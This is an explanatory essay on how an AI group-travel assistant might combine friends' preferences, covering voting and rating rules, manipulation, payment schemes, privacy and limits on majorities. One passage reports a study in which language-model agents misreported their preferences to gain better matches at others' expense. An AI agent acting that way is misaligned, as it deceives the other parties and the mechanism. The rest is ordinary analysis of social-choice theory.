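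A person's influence over a group can be mistaken for strength of preference. In *Dominance Weighted Social Choice Functions for Group Recommendations*, Rossi, Barile and Caso weighted each member of a group by Facebook activity. They used a version of PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search results, so members scored highly if friends, especially popular ones, directed a lot of activity at them. The researchers then had 14 groups of friends plan a day in a city. A weighted average of the members' choices matched 74 per cent of what the groups chose, compared with 64 per cent for an unweighted average. With only 46 participants, the difference may not hold up. If it did, it would show that popular people tend to get their way. That would help predict where the five friends will go, but it wouldn't show who minds most. An assistant that planned with these weights would add to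 the advantage popular members already have.

Past choices are useful evidence because people made them for other purposes, not to exaggerate their wishes in the current argument. But habit distorts them, and so do earlier group decisions, as with Eva's ten dinners at the steakhouse. *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (2026) gives members who don't adapt to a group priority over those who do. That makes sense for someone who can't adapt, such as a person with a nut allergy, but it also rewards stubbornness. If Eva has gone along with her friends for years, the system will treat her as adaptable and give her wishes less weight, even when she does have a strong one.

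Silence is hard to interpret, because a member who writes nothing may be indifferent, shy, resigned or out of signal. In *GroupTravelBench*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants find out what quiet members want, using 650 trips with simulated travellers. Each traveller had a hidden list of preferences graded as must, prefer, avoid or reject. They revealed one to three preferences at the start, then spoke only if the assistant addressed them by name or violated one of their strong preferences. The best of nine models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uncovered 64 per cent of the preferences, and no other model uncovered more than 31 per cent. Real friends volunteer more than these travellers, whom the researchers kept quiet on purpose, and newer models may ask more questions. Even so, an assistant that knows a third of what people want shouldn't assume that they are indifferent about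 the rest.

Prompting the whole group may not be enough. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charities. A language-model facilitator increased the number of messages, but mainly by adding its own. The people did not participate more. Asking each member privately seems more promising, because answering takes less courage and Ana's enthusiasm can't influence Eva's reply if Eva hasn't seen it.

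### Comparing one person's points with another's

Even if everyone answers a private question honestly, the assistant doesn't know whether one of Eva's points represents the same strength of feeling as one of Ana's. The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if it were the same for every feeling (quoted in Levy and Peart 2016). If all of Eva's feelings were fainter in the same proportion, she would still make the same choices and accept the same gambles.

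In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that, because no one can observe another person's satisfaction, the claim that Eva loses more than Ana gains is not a scientific finding. He thought people could still make such claims, but that they rest on an ethical assumption. Murray Rothbard's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* describes the assumption as "equal capacity for satisfaction" in similar circumstances, and objects that the phrase is hard to make sense of. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reprint of a 1938 comment, Robbins (1997) calls the practical implications of his differences with a fellow economist, Roy Harrod, "very slender". For a group assistant, Robbins's assumption amounts to a sensible default of counting everyone's points equally unless there is evidence that they differ.

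Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up preferences, thought that such evidence exists. He began *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by conceding that simply summing everyone's utility had not withstood criticism. In his view, people compare satisfactions by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes and body. Ana should ask how she would feel on the trail with Eva's knee rather than her own. If people with the same body and history would react alike, then differences between people have causes that others can learn about. Such comparisons are imprecise, but friends make them all the time. An assistant can do something similar by asking what would be bad about the hike. Two people might both rate it 0, one because "my knee swells up for a week" and the other because "I find trees boring", but few people would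 consider those reasons equally strong.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng also defends comparison, using a unit proposed by the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. If Eva would be thirty units happier on the boat than on the hike, and Ana four units happier on the hike, Eva would lose more by not getting her choice. The unit gives the comparison a definite meaning, provided that a barely perceptible increase matters equally whoever feels it. In practice, though, an assistant won't measure each person's threshold of perception before planning an outing.

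Sen showed that an exact comparison is often unnecessary. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he argued that we can be confident the other Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained, even without knowing exactly how to weigh his feelings against theirs. Sen's partial comparability allows a range of weights and accepts a conclusion only if it holds for all of them. The boat trip has the highest total whenever Eva's points have a weight between 0.8 and 4, so an assistant that thinks the right weight is between 0.9 and 3 can recommend the boat without choosing an exact one. If 0.5 also seems possible, it can't, and it should tell the friends that the answer depends on how much weight Eva's points get.

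### Rescaling everyone's ratings from 0 to 10

Instead of judging exchange rates, a developer can put all the ratings on one scale automatically. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) notes that researchers have used various forms of this normalisation because users rate on different internal scales. The simplest form stretches each member's ratings so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 10:

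*r*′ᵢ(*x*) = 10 × (*r*ᵢ(*x*) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are member *i*'s lowest and highest ratings.

| Member | Hike | Boat trip | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, each | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Eva | 0 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Sum | 40 | 28.3 | 10 |

The hike now wins by a wide margin under the additive rule. Rescaling multiplies the gaps between Ana's ratings by five and the gaps between Eva's by less than two, which treats everyone as having the same amount at stake between their best and worst options. That would be right if Eva just spread her numbers more widely than the others, but badly wrong if her friends would enjoy any of the three outings, as their ratings of 8, 7 and 6 suggest. Rescaling corrects for different uses of the scale by erasing differences in how much people care, which were the reason for adding up ratings.

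Philosophers call this method the zero-one rule. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the rule is the only way to compare preferences and that it is unfair, and concluded that well-being can't consist in getting what one prefers. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub replies that Hausman fails to show that the rule is the only way. Weintraub also argues that Hausman's reasoning would undermine other plausible conceptions of well-being, but neither objection makes the rule any fairer to Eva.

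The result also depends on which options are on the list. If the hotel also offered a free timeshare presentation and all five friends rated it 0, Ana's 8, 7 and 6 would become 10, 8.75 and 7.5, while Eva's numbers would stay the same. The boat trip would then win with 43.3, against 40 each for the hike and the museum, because of an option that nobody would choose. Eva could therefore help herself just by suggesting the presentation. A developer could avoid this by rescaling each member's ratings over dozens of past outings, but would still have to assume that everyone's enjoyment varies by the same amount from outing to outing.

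### What each friend can gain by exaggerating

A strategic report is a preference that someone misstates to get a better result. If everyone reported honestly, the additive rule would choose the boat trip, but Eva likes the museum slightly more. If she knows roughly what the others think, she can claim 0 for the hike, 0 for the boat and 10 for the museum.

| Reports | Hike | Boat trip | Museum | Choice |
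|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 32 | 33 | 30 | Boat trip |
| Eva claims 0, 0, 10 | 32 | 28 | 34 | Museum |
| Eva does so and Ana claims 10, 0, 0 | 34 | 21 | 28 | Hike |
| All five exaggerate | 40 | 0 | 10 | Hike |

When everyone gives their favourite 10 and the rest 0, each option's total is ten times the number of people who favour it, so the majority wins again. Eva, who exaggerated to gain one point, ends up losing five. Ana's exaggeration alone is enough for the hike to win. Once she has claimed 10, 0 and 0, the hike has 34 points, and the most that Eva could give her alternatives would bring the boat trip to 31 or the museum to 28. The additive rule therefore protects a minority with strong feelings only as long as the majority doesn't exaggerate, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to restrain majorities.

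Least misery has a different weakness, which is that one exaggerated low rating can change the result. Ana prefers the boat trip to the museum, so she rates the museum 0. The museum's lowest rating falls from 6 to 0, and the boat trip wins with a lowest rating of 5. If Eva then rates the boat trip 0, all three outings tie at 0 and the rule produces no winner.

It is unclear how often friends would exaggerate like this. Lubos and colleagues associate hidden agendas mainly with professional settings such as recruitment and funding decisions. Rossi and colleagues were more cautious. In their first study, they had participants tick activities instead of rating them, to keep them from reasoning strategically. Embarrassment probably deters some people, since anyone who falsely claims to hate boats has to keep up the pretence for the rest of the holiday.

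Embarrassment is less likely to restrain an AI agent that negotiates for its user. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language-model agents in procedures that match participants according to their stated preferences. One of these, the Boston mechanism, is known to reward some false reports. Agents that could see everyone's preferences misreported their own, and when they did so often, they were likely to get an equal or better match at others' expense. Under another procedure open to manipulation, misreporting often backfired. If each of the five friends sent an agent to bargain over the free day, the assistant should expect some ratings to be tactical.

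### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that changing the voting rule can't get rid of this problem. Their theorem covers rules that use everyone's rankings to pick exactly one winner, without chance. If at least three options can win, then either one member is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or in some cases a member can get a result they prefer by giving a false ranking.

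A familiar example is the wasted vote. Suppose Ana and Ben vote for the hike, Chloe and Dev vote for the museum, and Eva, in this version, votes for the boat, with the museum as her second choice. If the assistant breaks ties alphabetically, they all go hiking, which is Eva's last choice. If Eva votes for the museum instead, it wins and she gets her second choice.

The theorem guarantees only that such a case exists, not that it is common or easy to spot. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) constructs 600 small elections with five voters to test whether language models can find false ballots that help them. The paper does not yet report how the models did, but it calculates how often a ballot filled in at random would help. In the 300 elections where some false ballot would help, a random one did so 22 per cent of the time, ranging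 from 13 per cent under the Borda count to 30 per cent under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option in each round. So most lies fail even where a helpful one exists. The voters in these elections also see all the other ballots. Finding a helpful lie is harder when an assistant collects preferences privately, though not much harder among old friends who all know that Eva hates hiking.

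The theorem also assumes that members may rank the options in any order. If their preferences are single-peaked, as in Black's theorem, the assistant can safely choose the median favourite. Suppose four friends want to leave at 8:00 and Eva at 10:00. The average is 8:24, and Eva can move it to exactly 10:00 by asking for 18:00. The median is 8:00 whatever she asks for. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that members can manipulate the average in this way but not the median. But the median resists manipulation because it ignores how far Eva's preferred time is from the others'.

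Medians can also contradict each other when questions are linked. Ana wants to walk for one hour and spend three at lunch, a total of four hours. Ben wants three hours of walking and one at lunch, also a total of four, and Chloe wants one hour of each, a total of two. The medians are one hour of walking, one hour at lunch and a total of four hours. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* shows that, for all but the simplest linked questions, no rule can always be consistent and immune to manipulation while also meeting two requirements of equal treatment.

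The theorem still applies when members give ratings instead of rankings, because Gibbard proved a broader version that covers ratings. The ways to avoid it are to make members give something up for their choices or to use chance.

### Charging Eva for the change of plan

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment charges each member for what their presence costs the others. It takes its name from three economists, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published the main ideas in 1961, 1971 and 1973. The assistant chooses the option *x*\* with the highest total rating, and member *i* pays

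*p*ᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *r*ⱼ(*x*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *r*ⱼ(*x*\*)

The first term is the best total the others could have had without this member, and the second is the total they get from the chosen option.

Without Eva, the four others would have gone on the hike, which they rate 32 in total. With her, they go on the boat trip, which they rate 28, so she pays 4 points' worth of money. Without Ana, the remaining four ratings add up to 24 for the hike, 26 for the boat and 24 for the museum, so the group would have taken the boat anyway and Ana pays nothing. Ben, Chloe and Dev pay nothing for the same reason.

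Eva now does best by stating her true ratings. Whichever outing the group takes, she ends up with her own enjoyment plus the others' total, minus 32, which comes to 0 for the hike, 1 for the boat and −2 for the museum. She can influence only the choice of outing, and the assistant picks the one with the highest sum of her stated rating and the others' total. If her ratings are true, that is the outing that leaves her best off. If she claims 0, 0 and 10, she gets the museum but pays 8 points for a visit worth 6 to her. Ana can't gain by misstating her ratings either. If she raises her rating for the hike to 10, the hike wins, but she pays 2 points and is left with 6, when the boat would have given her 7 for free.

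The argument depends on turning points into money. Stanford's chapter assumes that each member's benefit is the value of the outcome to them in money, minus what they pay. But people's willingness to pay reflects their wealth as well as the strength of their preference. Suppose the four friends would each pay €10 for a point of enjoyment, and Eva, a student, would pay €5. The totals become €320 for the hike, €305 for the boat and €270 for the museum, so the hike wins although nobody's feelings have changed. If Eva were rich enough to pay more than €40 a point, the group would go to the museum. The payments make people report honestly what an outing is worth to them in euros, but the assistant needs to know how strongly they feel about it.

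It also matters who receives the money. Splitting Eva's payment among the friends she inconvenienced would give them a reason to increase it by exaggerating, even though the split seems fair. If Ana raised her rating for the hike to 8.5, the boat would still win and Eva would pay 4.5 instead of 4. To avoid this, the money would have to go to someone outside the group.

Friendship also causes problems, because the formula assumes that members care only about their own enjoyment of the outing and their own payment. If Ana doesn't want Eva to pay, she can lower her rating for the hike to 7, which cuts Eva's bill to 3 without changing the outing. If all four do this, Eva pays nothing. These lies are kind, but members can also coordinate lies for their own gain, and Stanford's chapter lists collusion as a weakness of the method. If Dev shared Eva's tastes and both claimed 0, 0 and 10, the museum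 would win with 38 points. It would still win if either one's ratings were removed, so neither would pay.

Charging for a favour may also change how people see it. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a small fine. Eva might likewise stop feeling that she owes her friends anything once she has paid €20 for the boat. The payments are better suited to software. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a version of Groves's idea for language-model agents whose reports of relevance determine how the system allocates a limited number of places. For five people on holiday, the calculation is more useful than the payments. The assistant can tell them how much the others would lose and Eva would gain from the change of plan, but without the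 payments it has no guarantee that the ratings are honest.

### Quadratic voting, point budgets and drawing a name

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, lets members buy as many votes as they like, at a price in credits equal to the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and five cost 25. Suppose a member would gain *u* from winning and believes each extra vote raises the chance of winning by *q*. Buying *v* votes is then worth *quv* − *v*², which is highest at *v* = *qu*/2. If *q* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. In the choice between the hike and the boat, Eva might buy five votes and the others one each, so the boat would win five to four, as under the additive rule.

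The assumption about *q* is reasonable for a large electorate but not for five friends. If Eva guesses that the others will buy four votes between them, she has no reason to buy five when just over four would win. Ana might in turn buy fewer votes and rely on Ben's. If the credits cost money, wealth matters again. If the assistant instead gives each friend 25 free credits and there is only one question, leftover credits are worthless, so all five spend everything on five votes each and the hike wins by 20 to 5.

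A fixed budget of points has the same problem. If each member divides 100 points among the outings in proportion to their true ratings, the boat trip gets about 179, the museum 169 and the hike 152. But Eva can put all her points on the museum, which then wins with 214, and if everyone backs only their favourite, the hike wins with 400. A budget shows how strongly people feel only if they have something else to spend it on. If the 100 points also had to cover dinner and the departure time, or if members could save them for later decisions, Eva would have to give up influence over those choices to avoid the hike. Even then, equal budgets assume that everyone cares equally about the whole set of decisions, which is somewhat more plausible than rescaling's assumption that everyone cares equally about a single decision.

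The assistant could also draw one member's name and book that person's favourite outing. Nobody gains by lying, because a member's answer matters only if the assistant draws their name, and then they get what they asked for. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, a draw of this kind is the only rule based on rankings under which nobody gains by lying and the group never ends up with one option when everyone prefers another.

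For the five friends, the draw gives the hike an 80 per cent chance and the museum 20 per cent. Eva can expect 1.2 points, compared with 5 if the boat trip were certain. The boat can never win, because it is nobody's favourite. The draw gives a minority a fair share of the chances, so over a long holiday it could sometimes get its way. People have no reason to lie about their favourite, but the draw ignores how strongly they feel, which matters in a case like Eva's.

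### Strong wishes with private reasons

Eva may have told the assistant in a private message that she rates the hike 0 because of a heart condition that her friends don't know about. This would be very strong evidence of how much the choice matters to her, and the assistant should handle it very carefully. Lubos and colleagues write that group decisions often depend on private information, such as physical condition, and see people's reluctance to share it as one reason few groups use recommender systems.

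Stanford's chapter applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to such cases. In her view, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, it is appropriate to share a runner's heart rate with a coach to improve training, but not with an advertising network. Likewise, the assistant can use Eva's diagnosis to plan the day, but this doesn't entitle it to tell Ana. OpenAI avoided the problem in ChatGPT's group chats by leaving out personal memory.

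The assistant can act on a need without using the reason for it. *Consilience* (2026) includes a template for test cases about groups of travellers that marks a step-free route as a "must" and records the traveller's background in a separate field. In Eva's case, "no steep climbs: must" is enough to plan the day. The part of the system that searches for outings and writes to the group doesn't need her diagnosis, and leaving it out is safer than including it with an instruction not to disclose it.

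Even then, the choice itself may give her away. If the four others know that the assistant adds up ratings and they compare their own, they can work out that the boat beat the hike only because Eva rated it more than 4 points higher. If the assistant publishes averages, they can calculate her exact rating. For example, if the hike averaged 6.4 and the four others each gave it 8, Eva gave it 0. Lubos and colleagues discuss explanations that describe the group's preferences as a whole without attributing them to anyone, which makes the explanations somewhat less clear. These might hide one person in a group of forty, but they can't do much to hide a single dissenter among five.

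If the assistant asks everyone privately about health, money and accessibility before it suggests any outings, it can leave the hike off the list, and Eva never has to argue against it. It can also ask her what she is willing to let the others know. When it recommends the boat, it can give a true reason that reveals less, such as that nobody ranks the boat last. If Ana asks whether someone objected to hiking, it should decline to discuss individual answers, and it should do so in every group, because declining only when there is a secret would reveal that there is one. It should not invent a reason, such as a closed trail, because Ana could look up the trail, and the friends would then have grounds to doubt everything else the assistant had told them.

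People can also exaggerate by giving reasons that the others can't check. Asking early helps here too, because members who state their needs before they see the options can't easily tailor them to a favourite. The assistant will still occasionally plan around an invented bad knee. Four people would then miss a hike, which is less serious than ignoring a real heart condition that could put Eva in hospital.

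## What a majority should not be able to override

The assistant has so far treated Eva's 0 for the hike as only a number, but she could have several reasons for it. She might find hikes dull. She might have an injured knee that would swell for a week after the climb. Or she might have a prepaid museum ticket for four o'clock. She would miss the museum if she hiked, but the boat would get her there for the last hour.

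Majority rule chooses the hike and the additive rule chooses the boat trip, whatever Eva's reason. Better measurement wouldn't distinguish the cases either if she would be equally miserable in all of them. Yet most people would say her knee gives her a stronger claim on her friends than boredom does.

The money for Eva's ticket is gone wherever the group goes, so the price alone is no reason to visit the museum. But she made a plan in good faith, and her friends would be undoing it. Her complaint is stronger if they knew about the ticket and weaker if she bought it after promising them the day, though neither fact changes how she feels. The others could also settle most of her complaint by paying her back, but they couldn't make up for a swollen knee that way.

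### Urgency and strength of preference

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, distinguished two ways of comparing what is at stake for different people. A subjective standard uses only their preferences, while an objective standard also uses other facts, such as whether someone's health is at risk. He argued that judging the urgency of people's claims by a subjective standard gives answers that strongly conflict with our intuitions. In his best-known example, a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man evidently wants the monument more than the food, but other people have a stronger reason to help him eat than to help him build it.

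On this view, Eva's knee is more urgent than her boredom even if she minds both equally. John Rawls argued similarly, in a passage quoted as an epigraph in the book *Preferences*, that the intensity of a desire doesn't justify satisfying it, just as the strength of a conviction doesn't prove it true.

Scanlon was less confident about why urgency should count. He thought we do seem to use objective criteria, but found the reasons for using them inconclusive and possibly circular, since we may call health urgent only because we already believe people have strong claims to it. An objective standard could also become patronising. If Eva would happily put up with a swollen knee to see a rare orchid on the trail, an assistant that ruled out the hike for her own good would be ignoring what she wants. The assistant can avoid this by using urgency only to judge what Eva may ask of the others, and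 by letting her drop the claim whenever she likes.

### Small gains for many people

Scanlon later used another case to question whether claims should be added up at all. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. He is getting very painful electric shocks, and the only way to spare him is to interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes while millions of people are watching. A utilitarian, as Politika explains, compares the viewers' total enjoyment with Jones's pain. If each viewer would lose one point from an interruption and Jones would lose a thousand from the shocks, then any audience of more than a thousand is a reason to leave him there. Most people think the size of the audience is irrelevant.

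Numbers may still matter in some cases. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, compares two choices. In the first, we can save either one person from death or many from paralysis. In the second, we can save either one person from death or many from a mild headache. "Pure aggregation" lets a large enough group win in both choices, and "anti-aggregation" never does. Many people favour "limited aggregation", under which enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. Scanlon explained the difference by arguing that paralysis is serious enough to be "relevant" to death and a headache is not.

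*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) turns this into a procedure for health care. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. The decision-maker finds the strongest competing claim, discards every claim too weak in comparison, and chooses the option whose remaining claims have the highest total strength.

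Voorhoeve decides which claims are too weak to count by imagining each person choosing between their own claim and a stranger's, with as much concern for themselves as morality permits. Someone may use their own resources to avoid paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so their claim counts. They may not let the stranger die to spare themselves a headache, so that claim doesn't count, however many people share it.

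We can test the two ideas together on the choice between the hike and the boat trip. If Eva's only complaint is boredom, Ana may decently prefer a slightly better day for herself to sparing a stranger a dull one, so her claim to the hike is relevant, as are her friends' claims. But she may not decently prefer that slightly better day to sparing someone a week of pain. For the table, we assume that everyone except Eva gains one point from the hike, that Eva gains five from the boat trip, and that a point counts the same at every level.

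| Group | Eva's reason | Adding all claims | Adding only relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | Boredom | Boat trip, 5 to 4 | Boat trip, 5 to 4 |
| 5 people | Injured knee | Boat trip, 5 to 4 | Boat trip; the 4 points don't count |
| 20 people | Boredom | Hike, 19 to 5 | Hike, 19 to 5 |
| 20 people | Injured knee | Hike, 19 to 5 | Boat trip; the 19 points don't count |

So with five friends the philosophical dispute makes no difference, and with twenty it matters only if Eva has a serious reason. The test also shows that an assistant that limits how it adds up claims must still judge how urgent each one is. Voorhoeve measures claims by health-related well-being. An assistant that used Eva's ratings instead would find a gain of five points in each row and couldn't distinguish the knee problem from boredom.

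### The case for adding up every claim

People who would add up all claims can fairly object that the ratings in the bottom row of the table are wrong. A scale from 0 to 10 is too short to measure an injury. If Ana's extra enjoyment is worth one point, a week of pain might be worth fifty, and nineteen people's mild preference for the hike would total far less. In that case the assistant needs a longer scale, not a limit on adding.

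Adding up everyone's losses works for a group chat but not for Jones, because a large enough audience will outweigh any finite amount of pain. Defenders of adding usually reply that nobody can imagine millions of small losses, so we shouldn't trust our reactions to them. The philosopher Alastair Norcross also notes that societies accept some road deaths for faster journeys, which looks like trading lives for convenience. One response is that a driver accepts a tiny risk for her own benefit, whereas Jones would certainly suffer, and for other people's benefit.

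Public opinion gives less support to those who think enough small harms can add up to outweigh a large one. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64 per cent would let enough cases of paraplegia, but no number of headaches, outweigh a death. Only 4 per cent would let enough of either outweigh a death, and 31 per cent would let neither. The respondents were mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve calls them unrepresentative. He also cites Oregon's attempt in 1990 to set priorities for its public health insurance. Officials ranked capping teeth above treating life-threatening appendicitis because it was more cost-effective, and the public was outraged. The philosopher Daniel Hausman attributes the outrage to compassion for the dying rather than to any principle about adding up harms. Voorhoeve answers that his principle comes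 from compassion as well as respect.

Limited aggregation has structural problems that matter more for software, because a program has to handle every case. One is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose a rescuer can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger, and should save the billion. If the rescuer could also save one person from death, a finger might be too minor to count beside a life. The rescuer should then save the thousand, even though the person facing death dies either way. Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. You may keep your spare room empty, but not after an old friend asks for the bed you promised him. You could still give the bed to an asylum seeker, because that need is important enough to justify disappointing your friend. Your friend's request rules out leaving the room empty even if he never gets the bed.

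Tomlin raises a problem with mixed groups. Suppose that saving ten people from severe impairment narrowly outweighs saving one from death, and that ten people with mild impairments are then added to each side. Suppose also that a claim counts only if it is relevant to the strongest claim against it. The mild impairments on the dying person's side count, because they compete with severe impairment, but those on the other side don't, because they compete with death. Adding the same claims to both sides therefore strengthens only the dying person's side. Measuring every claim against the strongest one overall avoids this, but Tomlin argues that it also has counter-intuitive results. Groups of friends are nearly always mixed, with a bad knee on one side, for example, and a tendency to seasickness on the other.

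Joe Horton has argued that limited aggregation also gives unacceptable results over several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that this objection relies on doubtful principles about successive choices. According to *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, some versions of limited aggregation can't avoid cases where two groups that each lose separately win when combined. An assistant using such a version might plan a holiday differently if it decided day by day than if it planned the whole trip at once.

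The intuition behind limited aggregation may partly be about how badly off people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Derek Parfit in which Blue faces 100 days of pain and many others face 10 days each. Parfit thought most people would help Blue even if more than ten others could be spared their pain instead. But if everyone faces 100 days, it seems clearly better to spare each of the others 10 days than to spare Blue all 100, even though Blue would gain far more than any of them. Parfit's explanation is that people have stronger claims the worse off they are. That supports giving extra weight to low ratings, as the square-root rule does, without discarding anyone's claim.

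The philosophical question is still open. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, tries to justify a form of limited aggregation by comparing individuals' claims, without directly counting people. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, writes that the moral theory he built on justifying our actions to each person may well have been a mistake. But the two sides can agree on much of what a group assistant should do. Someone who adds up all claims can still support a firm rule against injuring a member for a slightly better outing, because an assistant that has only a rating to judge by would too often underestimate the injury.

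### Where the group goes and whether Eva goes

The assistant booked the hike as the group's outing and cancelled Eva's museum visit so that she would come along. Four people's preference for the hike supports the choice of outing. It gives much less support to the cancellation, because whether Eva goes is a personal matter, a part of the plan that concerns one member and that only that member should decide.

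John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of such a boundary in *On Liberty* (1859). He used the phrase "tyranny of the majority", popularised by Alexis de Tocqueville, and warned that majorities oppress people through social pressure as well as law. He argued that society may compel someone only to prevent harm to others, though it may advise, persuade or plead with them for their own good. By this standard, Ana may beg Eva to come on the hike, but she may not have the assistant cancel Eva's ticket. Mill's point about social pressure also applies to the assistant's wording. If the assistant posts "Everyone's excited for the hike!", the one person who isn't will find it harder to refuse.

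The boundary is hard to draw because few decisions affect only one person. If Eva stayed home, Ana would miss her company, and a guide who requires five people might cancel the hike. Mill would distinguish an injury to Ana's interests from mere disappointment, but a cancelled hike is a real loss to four people. Even so, they would have a right to Eva's participation only if she had agreed to it, and she never did.

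Robert Dahl suggested another limit on majorities in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), one that comes from democracy itself. A majority can't consistently claim to govern democratically while taking away the minority's political rights. For the friends, this would rule out a vote to stop asking Eva for her ratings, but it wouldn't protect her free day, because four people can outvote her through a fair procedure and send her up the mountain.

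In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about one's own enjoyment of something, from external preferences, about what other people should get or do. He argued that counting external preferences undermines the equality that makes adding up preferences attractive, because one person's share then depends on what others think of them. Suppose the four friends would each enjoy the hike and the boat trip equally, at 7, but rate the hike 8 because they think Eva needs the exercise. Without the extra point from each friend, the hike totals 28 and the boat trip 33. There is also no longer a majority for the hike, since only Eva prefers one outing to the other.

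H. L. A. Hart objected that counting an external preference counts one person's wish once, not twice. Leaving it out ignores something that person cares about. Dworkin's proposal would also exclude preferences based on kindness. If Ana lowered her rating for the hike because she would hate to watch Eva limp, the assistant would have to raise it again. Many preferences are also mixed. When Ana wants Eva's company, her own enjoyment depends on where Eva is. The assistant can't fully separate personal preferences from external ones, but it can ask each member "How much would you enjoy this yourself?" instead of "What should the group do?", and ask separately whether they want to give way to someone else.

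### Sen's liberal paradox

Respecting personal matters can conflict with following a preference that everyone shares, as Amartya Sen proved in 1970, so an assistant cannot always do both. Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it or nobody does.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
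|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort more. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it concerns only what Prude reads, so Prude should decide. He prefers nobody, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it.
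2. The choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it concerns only what Lewd reads, so Lewd should decide. Lewd reading it therefore ranks above nobody reading it.
3. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it.

Together these rankings form a cycle, so each option loses to another. If nobody reads the book, Lewd doesn't get to decide what he reads. If Lewd reads it, both would rather Prude did. If Prude reads it, he does so against his will.

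Sen's theorem generalises this. No rule can accept every combination of rankings, always leave some option unbeaten, follow unanimous strict preferences, and give at least two people each the final say over at least one pair of options. If both people have the final say over the same pair, they contradict each other whenever they disagree. If their pairs share one option, the book example applies. If their pairs have no option in common, suppose Ana decides between *x* and *y* and Eva between *z* and *w*. Ana ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, Eva ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*, and everyone else also prefers *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*. Ana's say puts *x* above *y*, unanimity puts *y* above *z*, Eva's say puts *z* above *w*, and unanimity puts *w* above *x*, which completes a cycle.

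The same conflict could come up on the friends' free day. Ana and Eva each want to keep their own phone but would love the other to leave hers at the hotel. Both would rather bring no phones than two. If each decides about her own phone, both bring them, and both like the day less than if neither had.

In 1974, Allan Gibbard proposed resolving the conflict by letting people waive their rights. Ana and Eva can agree to leave both phones behind, and an assistant that knows what they want could suggest it. The agreement may not hold, since each would still like to slip her phone into her bag. Sen objected that enforcing such contracts can violate the liberty they were supposed to respect. Someone would have to check Eva's bag, or watch Prude to make sure he was really reading.

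Sen preferred to give unanimity less force. Prude wants to read the book only to stop Lewd from reading it. If Prude respects Lewd's choices enough not to want that preference counted, the third step fails and Lewd gets the book. This resembles Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences, except that Prude himself chooses to set his preference aside.

Greater tolerance could also avoid the conflict. If Prude cared mainly about what he read himself, he would rank his own reading last, and the unanimous preference that causes the conflict would disappear. Friends are often this tolerant, but a developer can't rely on every group to be.

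Robert Nozick objected in 1974 to treating rights as part of a group ranking. In his view, people settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and any collective choice concerns what remains. In Amartya Sen's example, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, and no one is entitled to change that result just because both would prefer another. An assistant can apply this view by asking each member about their personal matters, fixing the answers, and then combining preferences about the rest of the plan. This misses some outcomes that everyone would prefer, but the members can still reach them by making a deal.

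### Hard constraints

An assistant can implement the same order with hard constraints. It first removes every option that violates any member's constraint, then applies its aggregation rule to the remaining options, so no gain to the others can bring back a removed option. If Eva's injured knee rules out the hike, the boat trip and the museum remain. The boat trip beats the museum by four votes to one and by 33 points to 30, so majority rule and the additive rule now agree. Only least misery still picks the museum.

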